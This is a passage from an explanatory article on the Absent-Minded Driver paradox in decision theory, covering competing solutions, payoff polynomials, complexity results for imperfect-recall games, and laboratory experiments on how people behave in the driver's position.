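Yudkowsky (2016), in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, reaches 2/3 in the same way and compares the driver's situation to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum of money in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a smaller sum untouched. The player's choice is correlated with the prediction, although the choice comes too late to affect it. The driver faces no predictor, but his decisions at the two intersections are correlated because he reasons in the same way from the same information each time. Yudkowsky calls this a logical correlation. Two calculators given the same problem show the same answer for a similar reason, without either affecting the other.

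One reader objected that Aumann, Hart and Perry had already dismissed this idea when they wrote of a "mysterious psychic process". Dai replied that Aumann, Hart and Perry were criticising the reasoning that leads to p = 4/9. The comparison with calculators shows that no influence has to pass between the intersections. The disagreement is about what to hold fixed when the driver compares his options. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver changes only his choice at the current intersection, while a driver who chooses a rule changes his choice at both.

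With the usual payoffs, this disagreement does not affect what a driver who planned well should do, since under both approaches he should continue with probability 2/3. It matters if he planned badly, like the driver who mistakenly planned to exit when the payoffs were 1, 0 and 2. He can correct the mistake by choosing a rule on the road.

### Why the answer is not 4/9

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver also expects to repeat his present choice, but the only plan he does not want to change is p = 4/9, because he weighs the payoffs differently.

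Suppose the driver has planned to continue with probability 4/9 and is considering 2/3. Scaled to one trip, he adds 4p − 3p², for the case where he is at the first intersection, to (4/9)(4 − 3p), for the case where he is at the second. The factor 4/9 is the probability that his old plan takes him to the second intersection. Switching to 2/3 would raise the first term by 4/27 and lower the second by 8/27, so he keeps 4/9. A driver who chooses one rule for the whole trip switches, because he considers only the first term. That term already includes the payoff from trips that reach the second intersection, since they all began at the first.

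The second term does not change the best p if the driver also follows the rule at the first intersection. The driver then reaches the second intersection with probability p instead of 4/9, and the second term becomes p(4 − 3p), which equals the first. The total is 2(4p − 3p²), which is highest at p = 2/3. One of Dai's readers made this calculation. Another, pengvado, rejected the average payoff per visit as a goal because it counts a trip through both intersections twice, although the driver receives the payoff only once.

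| What the driver maximises | Formula | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per trip | 4p − 3p² | 2/3 |
| Payoff counted once for every visit | 2(4p − 3p²) | 2/3 |
| Average payoff per visit | 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p) | 0.53 |
| Payoff from here on, if his old plan was q | 4p − 3p² + q(4 − 3p) | 4/9, when q is also the best p |

As the second row shows, double counting alone does not change the best p here, because every trip with a nonzero payoff passes through both intersections. Dividing by 1 + p, the average number of visits, lowers it to 0.53.

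Double counting does matter if the first exit pays something. If it pays 1, the best rule for the trip is p = 1/2, but counting the payoff at every visit gives 1 + 7p − 6p², which is highest at p = 7/12. Another LessWrong post of 2009, *Correlated decision making*, avoids the error by dividing each payoff among the decisions needed to earn it. The decision at the first intersection gets all the credit if the driver exits there and half if he continues, with the other half going to the decision at the second intersection. The sum of these credits, weighted by how often each decision occurs, is the payoff per trip.

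### What happens to the belief about location

The planning calculation does not use α, the driver's belief that he is at the first intersection. Dai concedes that this makes the solution unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. One reader replied that α depends on p, so the driver has to choose p before he can work out α.

A later commenter on the same post rejects α altogether, arguing that "I am at the first intersection and not at the second" is not a well-defined event, because on some trips the driver is at both. The commenter accepts that "I am at one of the two" is well defined, but it has probability 1, so seeing an intersection gives the driver nothing to update on. This argument goes too far, because at any given moment it is either true or false that the driver is at the first intersection, and someone could offer him a bet on it. But he does not need the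 odds for that bet to choose p.

Another reader described a way to keep α and still get 2/3, from a 2000 article by the economist Uzi Segal. If the driver is at the first intersection and continues, he will soon face what looks to him like the same problem again. Let V be the value of facing this problem. Then

V = αpV + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With the frequency belief, α = 1/(1 + p), the solution is V = 4p − 3p², the same as the payoff in the bar. However, this requires the driver, at p = 2/3, to value arriving at the second intersection at 4/3, which is odd because he can calculate now that being there will be worth 2.

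The single-rule method also handles partial information about location. Dai imagines that the driver gets a clue at each intersection that reads "first" or "second". On 49% of trips both clues read "first", on 49% both read "second", and on 2% both are correct. The driver's rule now needs two continuation probabilities, which he can choose as before by maximising the payoff per trip. The best values are 0.681 when the clue reads "first" and 0.653 when it reads "second", which give an expected payoff of 1.334, slightly more than 4/3.

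Each of these clues is correct 51% of the time. A reader considered clues that are equally reliable but independent of each other. The best rule is then to always continue after "first" and to continue with probability 0.306 after "second", which is worth 1.361. The independent clues are worth more because they differ between the two intersections on about half of all trips, which lets the driver behave differently at each. To find the best rule, he therefore has to know how the two clues are correlated as well as how reliable each one is.

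### A diagram with a node for the rule

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* extends the diagrams of causal decision theory to represent the decision maker as a computation whose results may appear in several places. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar device for games with forgetful players.

An ordinary influence diagram has a node for each decision, each chance event and each payoff. An arrow into a decision shows what the person knows when making it, and an arrow into a payoff or chance event shows what it depends on. Fox and colleagues use a *mechanised* diagram, which adds a second node for each of these to represent whatever governs it. For a decision, the added node represents the rule that gives the probability of each action.

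The driver's diagram has two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and a single rule node with an arrow to each. The arrows represent independent draws from the same distribution, like two tosses of the same coin. If the driver instead tossed the coin once in the bar, the diagram would need an extra node for that toss, with arrows to both decisions. Decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same options and the same kind of information. A person with perfect recall knows more at each later decision, so none of his decisions can share a rule.

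Fox and colleagues justify the shared node by citing Aumann, Hart and Perry's premise that the driver controls only his present action. But in the diagram, the driver sets the rule node, which determines his behaviour at both intersections. His expected payoff is therefore 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. This treatment is closer to Dai's view, and the diagram likewise does not include a belief about which intersection he is at.

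To show what the rule nodes add, Fox and colleagues compare two versions of matching pennies. In the usual game, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In the first version, Bob submits his move in advance and has to confirm it on the day of the game. If his two moves disagree, he forfeits. By then he has forgotten his first choice, but he knows he is making his second. He is in the same position as the footballer who forgets which way she decided to shoot.

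In the second version, Bob is absent-minded. The coins start heads up, and he decides whether to turn his over. If he leaves it, he later sees heads again and must decide once more, unable to remember whether he has already decided. If he turns the coin over at this second decision, he loses 2 to Alice. Otherwise the usual payoffs apply.

The ordinary diagram is the same for forgetful Bob and absent-minded Bob. It has no arrow from Bob's first decision to his second, which shows only that he lacks information about the first when he makes the second. The mechanised diagram has two rule nodes for forgetful Bob and one for absent-minded Bob. Fox and colleagues define absentmindedness as a rule node with arrows to more than one decision.

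Forgetful Bob could use one rule for submitting a move and another for confirming it, but absent-minded Bob can choose only a single probability t of turning the coin whenever he sees heads. If Alice shows heads half the time, his expected payoff is −2t(1 − t), because the probability that he leaves the coin and then turns it is t(1 − t). On average, he loses nothing if he always or never turns the coin, and half a point if t = 1/2.

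Neither version has an equilibrium if players can randomise only when they make each decision. Bob does best with a predictable rule, and Alice can then beat him every time. An equilibrium exists if Bob can toss a coin before the game and stick to the result.

### The seventeenth exit as a polynomial

To choose a rule, the driver needs only his expected payoff as a function of p. This function is a polynomial for any number of exits.

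Piccione and Rubinstein invited doubtful readers to imagine that the driver lives off the seventeenth exit. Suppose getting home is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0. He has to continue sixteen times and then exit, so his expected payoff is

p¹⁶(1 − p).

Its slope is p¹⁵(16 − 17p), so the best rule is p = 16/17, or about 0.94. This rule is worth only about 0.022. He turns off too early on 62% of trips, drives past his exit on 36%, and gets home on 2%. He would get home about once in 131,000 trips if he used a fair coin, and every time if he could count.

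If every payoff is zero except a positive one at the nth exit, the best probability p of continuing at each intersection is (n − 1)/n. For a payoff of 1 at the second exit, this gives p = 1/2 and an expected payoff of 1/4. *Imperfect-Recall Games* has a version with a payoff of 6 at the third exit, so the expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p). The best p is then 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 8/9.

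The seventeenth-exit example also shows how poor an action-optimal plan can be. A driver who expects to exit at all the other intersections must be at the first one. If he continues now, he will exit at the second and get 0, so he gains nothing by continuing. The plan p = 0 is therefore action-optimal, though it never takes him home.

### Every polynomial has a game

The payoff in every one-player game with imperfect recall is a polynomial in the player's probabilities. Conversely, every polynomial is the payoff of some such game, as Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) prove in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*.

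They construct the game from the polynomial's k terms, starting with a chance move that selects each term with probability 1/k. The branch for a term such as cx²y has two decision points in information set x and one in information set y. The player gets kc if she continues at all three and 0 if she leaves earlier. For the polynomial 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1, chance selects one of four branches, and the payoffs at their ends are 12, 20, −32 and −4.

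Applying this method to 4p − 3p² gives a different story from the driver's. A fair coin decides whether the highway has one intersection or two. If it has one, driving past it is worth 8. If it has two, driving past both is worth −6. Exiting is always worth 0, and the driver cannot tell the intersections apart. His expected payoff is ½(8p) + ½(−6p²) = 4p − 3p², so his best choice of p is again 2/3. Choosing a single rule is therefore the same problem in both stories, although a driver on the road would have different possibilities to consider about where he is.

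Absentmindedness appears in the polynomial as a power. A term contains p² only if some path goes through the same information set twice.

### How hard it is to find the best rule

With one kind of intersection and two options, finding the best rule means finding the highest point of a curve in one variable, which a computer can do easily. It becomes hard when there are many kinds of intersection or many options at each one.

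Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take much longer. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution.

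For planning-optimal strategies, the decision problem is whether some strategy reaches a given expected payoff. This is in P with perfect recall and NP-complete with imperfect recall but no absentmindedness. Without absentmindedness, no behavioural strategy does better than the best pure one, so every "yes" answer can be proved by giving a pure strategy that reaches the target.

Gimbert and colleagues show that when the player is absentminded, the question is complete for ∃ℝ, the *existential theory of the reals*. A problem in this class amounts to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. The class contains NP, and every problem in it can be solved using memory polynomial in the input's size, though perhaps not in polynomial time. To turn a set of polynomial equations into a game, Gimbert and colleagues make the payoff minus the sum of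 the squared polynomials, so the player can reach 0 exactly when the equations have a common solution.

For example, the equation p² = 1/2 becomes a game with the payoff −(p² − 1/2)². The player gets the maximum payoff of 0 only at p = 1/√2, which she cannot write as a fraction. This is partly why nobody has shown that the exact problem is in NP.

Accepting an approximate answer removes this difficulty but leaves the problem NP-complete. Tewolde and colleagues state this for a margin of error that stays fixed as the game grows. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the problem of reaching a target payoff is NP-hard even when the player has only one information set and no path is longer than three moves. This weakens the advice to work out the best rule again at each intersection, because someone with a large enough problem may be unable to work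 it out even once.

An action-optimal strategy is easier to find. The same paper shows that these strategies are exactly those that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test in optimisation. A strategy passes if, to a first approximation, no small permitted change to it would raise the payoff. The planning-optimal strategy always passes, so every game has at least one action-optimal strategy.

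Solving this task to high precision is complete for CLS, or *continuous local search*, at least in games like the driver's, where any information set that a strategy can reach is visited with a frequency above a lower bound given in the paper. CLS contains search problems that must have a solution because gradual improvement within a bounded region has to settle somewhere. It is the overlap of two larger classes, PPAD and PLS. In PPAD, a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution, as it does for Nash equilibria. In PLS, a solution must exist because step-by-step improvement among finitely many options has to end.

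Researchers do not expect every problem in CLS to have a polynomial-time solution, but these problems are probably not NP-hard. If one were, every problem in NP would have short proofs of "no" answers as well as "yes" answers. At moderate precision, the player can find an action-optimal strategy in polynomial time by starting from any strategy and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. But the resulting strategy may be bad, and it is NP-hard to determine whether any action-optimal strategy reaches a given payoff.

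These limits concern the worst case, so Tewolde and colleagues tested several methods on 61 problems, some of which model AI agents that cannot tell a simulated test from real use. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the true maximum, failed on all but very small problems. For finding action-optimal strategies, *regret matching* worked best. This method shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. It was often orders of magnitude faster than following the slope and found strategies that were at least as good.

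*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) takes another approach. Researchers had mostly used the link to polynomials to prove that games are hard, whereas this paper uses it to solve them, with methods that write polynomials as sums of squares. The driver's problem is a simple illustration of the idea. The difference between 4/3 and his expected payoff is

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

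A square is never negative, so no rule can be worth more than 4/3, and only p = 2/3 is worth that much.

### Forgetting that comes down to one's own actions

A player has *A-loss recall* if everything she forgets can be traced to forgetting which action she took at some earlier point. She still remembers that she made a choice there and what she has learned from chance events. This kind of forgetting is easier to deal with than some others, because an algorithm can find the best strategy in a one-player game of this kind in polynomial time.

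Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) prove that every game without absentmindedness can be converted into an equivalent one with A-loss recall. The two games have the same payoff polynomial, given that the probabilities at each information set add up to 1.

Changing the order of decisions sometimes removes the need to forget a result. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the forgotten result, suppose the person first chooses between left and right, then learns the result and decides whether to stop. If he stops, his first choice has no effect. He now has to forget which way he chose, but not the result. His best plan and its average payoff stay the same.

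For the general proof, Gimbert and colleagues have the player make a choice for every information set in a fixed order, forgetting each choice as she goes. They then set the payoffs so that the new game's polynomial matches the original game's. The new game can be enormous, because its tree has a branch for every combination of choices. They also describe games of size roughly n² for which even the smallest equivalent game grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ. The conversion therefore doesn't give a fast way to solve every game, as expected, since the original problem is NP-hard.

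The theorem implies that any forgetting short of absentmindedness can be represented as a person forgetting her own past actions. The driver's forgetting can't be represented this way, because the converted games keep the original information sets and have no absentmindedness. With his single information set, the payoff would have to be linear in p, but 4p − 3p² is not. Gilboa's model removes the squared term, but only by adding a second information set.

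## What people did in laboratory versions

The models concern what a rational driver should do, but economists have also run experiments to see what people do in the driver's position. Their main difficulty was finding participants who could think clearly about a decision without knowing whether they had already made it.

### Making people lose track

Huck and Müller did not try to induce absent-mindedness, because anyone alert enough to understand the driver's problem will normally remember having faced it a minute earlier. According to Deck and Sarangi, Huck and Müller thought narcotics might work but were unwilling to use them. Deck and Sarangi also list hypnosis and blows to the head as possibilities.

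Huck and Müller avoided the problem by giving the driver's two turns to two different people. Deck and Sarangi kept one person and used distraction. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, also kept one person, but relied on a large number of similar decisions.

The payoffs varied, so the predictions did too. Let a, b and c be the payoffs at the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road, with b the largest. The planning-optimal probability of continuing is

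(b − a)/(2(b − c)).

The time-consistent probability, which still looks best to a driver who expects his present choice to carry over to a later intersection, is

(b − a)/(3(b − c)).

With payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, the two formulas give 2/3 and 4/9. The second value is two thirds of the first unless the first formula gives more than 1. In that case, the driver should plan to continue every time.

### Two people on one trip

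Huck and Müller's experiment implements Gilboa's model, in which two agents decide in random order. Each player makes only one decision per trip, so nobody has to forget an earlier one.

Players who changed partners at random between rounds came close to the planning-optimal probability. In a second treatment, partners stayed the same, and pairs settled into one player always continuing and the other always exiting.

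Piccione and Rubinstein objected that Gilboa's game has equilibria the driver cannot reach. Two people in one of these fixed pairs do reach them if they have time to settle into different roles. Changing partners prevents this and so imposes the symmetry that Gilboa's game tree lacks.

Huck and Müller did not ask players for a plan beforehand, so their experiment cannot show whether plans and actions differ. It also gives no player control over both turns, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent driver believes he controls both. Deck and Sarangi are also concerned that a player who exits affects a partner's earnings. If people like to let others have a say, they will exit less often than they would alone.

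### Five seconds for each map

Deck and Sarangi recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas, often in busy places such as the student union, and gave them handheld computers. In each of 30 five-second periods, a student saw a road map with three payoffs between $1 and $5 and had to choose whether to exit or stay on the highway while also matching a letter for 10 cents. This technique, which psychologists call *divided attention*, is known to impair memory.

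Each of 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. A map appeared again even if the student had exited the first time, but the second choice then had no effect. This differs slightly from the original story, because half of all sightings are first sightings whatever the student does. But among the sightings that can affect the payoff, the share of first sightings is still 1/(1 + p), so the predictions are the same.

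Students then took a memory test, earning 25 cents for each correct answer. Excluding maps from the first and last periods, they correctly classified an average of 7.5 of 14 maps as seen or new, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. They recognised 63% of the maps they had seen, but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones.

On nine of the maps, the second exit paid the most, so memory mattered. The table covers six of these and leaves out three that students first saw in the first four periods, when they could still tell that a map was new. The last column combines the choices students made both times they saw a map.

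| Payoffs at first exit, second exit, end | Planning-optimal p | Time-consistent p | Share of choices to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2, 5, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

The first map is the original problem with a dollar added to every payoff. Students continued much less often than the best plan requires, and Deck and Sarangi regard this as evidence of the paradox. That interpretation is hard to accept given the rest of the table. On five of the six maps, students continued between 26% and 37% of the time, although the best probability of continuing ranges from 0.25 to 1. On the last map, they exited far too often by either standard. The last two maps differ only by a dollar at every destination, yet students treated them quite differently,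 which Deck and Sarangi also found puzzling.

False memory may explain some of the exiting. A student who wrongly believes that a map has appeared before will think the current exit is the second, where leaving pays most. Deck and Sarangi considered this explanation for the last map, but noted that false memory should affect choices on the other maps too.

Few students seem to have chosen at random. On the first map, 73% made the same choice at both sightings, compared with the 54% expected if everyone had chosen randomly each time with a 35% chance of continuing. They averaged $1.76, less than the $2 they would have earned by staying on the highway both times.

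### Programming the car

At the end of the session, the students made plans for four of the maps, with no time limit. Deck and Sarangi asked them to imagine programming a car that could not count exits, so a single instruction to exit or stay applied at both exits. Half the students chose the better instruction on all four maps.

On the first map in the table, only 24% of students had arrived where their program would have taken them, and 54% had left at the first exit themselves but then programmed the car to stay. The figures for the second map were similar, at 31% and 57%. On the map with payoffs 3, 5 and 1, where the better program is to exit, 73% had done what they later programmed the car to do.

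Levati and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. Students could not randomise between exits when programming the car, but they could when choosing separately at each sighting. Suppose a student programs the car to stay, the better of the two instructions, but stays with the optimal probability of 2/3 when choosing separately. The separate choices would lead to the same place as the program only 44% of the time, and to the first exit 33% of the time. This would look like inconsistency even though each choice was the best one available at the time. The students still left at the first exit more than 33% of the time, but they had only five seconds to decide, while their plans were untimed.

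Deck and Sarangi published a later version as *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* (2009). Levati and colleagues used its method of repeating maps but dropped the time limit.

### An urn for every decision

Levati and colleagues ran their experiment in Jena, Germany, in 2009 with 144 students, who earned an average of €35.40 in about two hours. For each map, a participant filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. An urn with 67 "continue" balls gave a probability of continuing of p = 0.67. Participants could set p to any whole percentage, both when planning and when acting.

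In the planning stage, each participant filled one urn for each of 56 maps (14 sets of payoffs, each in four background colours), and that urn applied at both intersections. In the action stage, each map came up twice, and participants filled a new urn each time. Extra maps brought the total to 144 decisions and took up the first ten periods, when participants could be certain they were seeing a map for the first time.

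For half the participants, the first urn applied to the first intersection and the second urn to the second. Levati and colleagues call this *induced* absentmindedness, because it depends on participants losing track. The results suggest that most did, since participants chose a probability of continuing only 0.02 to 0.03 higher at first sightings than at second ones, once the researchers controlled for how far the session had progressed.

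For the other half, the computer decided at random which of the two urns applied to which intersection. In this *imposed* version, participants cannot know where they are, even with a perfect memory. It resembles Gilboa's random order, with one person playing both agents. A participant who recognised a map could fill one urn with "continue" balls and the other with "exit" balls, like Huck and Müller's fixed pairs. The large number of maps made this difficult, and the data show no sign that participants did it.

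Ten of the 14 payoff sets produce a conflict between the planning-optimal and time-consistent probabilities. The table gives average probabilities of continuing for four of these sets and for all ten.

| Payoffs | Planning-optimal p | Time-consistent p | Induced: plan | Induced: action | Imposed: plan | Imposed: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
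| 0, 40, 10 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 30, 70, 30 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 30, 50, 10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Average of all ten | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

For all ten sets of payoffs and in all four groups, participants exited more often in the action stage than they had planned. (In each version, one group also guessed their location and the other did not.) Of these 40 differences, 37 are statistically significant at the 10% level, and the other three are in the imposed version. Levati and colleagues calculated that the probability of continuing in the action stage was on average 69% of the planned probability in the induced version and 85% in the imposed version. For a driver who switched from the planning-optimal probability to the time-consistent one, the figure would be 67%.

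The induced figure is very close, but the individual rows fit less well. Participants adjusted too little to the payoffs at both stages, so they continued too rarely where p should be high and too often where it should be low. With the original driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, the induced group that guessed its location continued with probability 0.44, the probability the time-consistent plan requires. The other three groups chose 0.53, 0.69 and 0.76.

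In the fourth row, the planning-optimal probability of continuing is 0.25, and participants continued with a probability of about 0.30, so they exited slightly less often than the theory recommends. It was important to ask for their plans as well, because they had planned to continue considerably more often than they did, and comparing only their actions with the theory would not show this.

### Guessing which intersection it is

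Two of the four groups guessed at every sighting whether they were at the first or second intersection, and bet on their guess. They chose the safest bet 85% of the time in the induced version and 81% of the time in the imposed version, where their guesses were no better than chance. Participants who had to rely on their memories were therefore about as unsure as those who could not have known the answer.

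These guesses help to explain why the gap was larger in the induced version. Levati and colleagues' table labels 63% of the induced group's guesses as "first", but its headings appear to be reversed. Across the ten sets of payoffs, participants continued with an average probability of about 0.64 when they guessed "first" and 0.25 when they guessed "second". Their overall average was 0.36, so most guesses must have been "second". The paper's regression implies that about 70% were, although only half of the sightings were second ones. The same calculation gives about 37% "second" guesses for the imposed version.

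A participant who overestimates the chance of being at the second intersection has a good reason to exit, even if, as Aumann, Hart and Perry argue, the driver controls only his present turn. With the original driver's payoffs, a participant who expects to use p = 2/3 at the other sighting is indifferent between exiting and continuing if this sighting is equally likely to be the first or the second, and does better to exit if the second seems at all more likely. The larger gap in the induced version could therefore come from false memory rather than from the reasoning that leads to time inconsistency.

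Participants in the imposed version also continued less often after guessing "second", though the gap was smaller. For the original driver's payoffs, their average probability of continuing was 0.59 after guessing "second" and 0.75 after guessing "first". This gap needs another explanation, because these participants knew that each urn was equally likely to apply to either intersection. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were.

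A map with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30 supports this suggestion. Exiting at once gets the highest payoff, and a driver who plans to do so has no reason to change course under either Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis or Aumann, Hart and Perry's. Participants planned to continue with probability 0.02 but did so with probability 0.23. They seem to have been thinking of the second intersection, where continuing would pay 30 and exiting only 10. The same habit led them to continue too often here, which a general bias towards exiting cannot explain.

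### Acting on a plan and being right to leave it

Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis also fails to predict what participants did. For three of the ten sets of payoffs, including the first row of the table, all four groups on average planned to continue less often than was optimal. A participant who expected to follow such a plan at the other sighting would do best to continue for certain at the current one. Instead, participants exited more often than they had planned.

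But Aumann, Hart and Perry were describing what a driver should do, which may differ from what people actually do. Participants in Jena also lost very little by deviating. With the original driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, using p = 0.49 at both intersections instead of the planned 0.77 lowers the expected payoff from about 13.0 to 12.4 units, or by less than half a cent.

The results also do not support Piccione and Rubinstein's account of rational choice on the road. In all three experiments, a choice applied to only one intersection, as Aumann, Hart and Perry assume, so a participant who thought it applied to both would have misunderstood the rules. To implement Piccione and Rubinstein's assumption, an experimenter would have to apply a new urn to the present intersection and any later one, without letting the participant learn from the change that a sighting had already occurred.

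More recently, *Temptation and Retirement Accounts* (Salaghe et al., 2020) uses the driver's problem to study why distracted investors abandon a prudent mix of safe and risky assets when risky ones tempt them. The driver's own change of mind, however, does not involve temptation.
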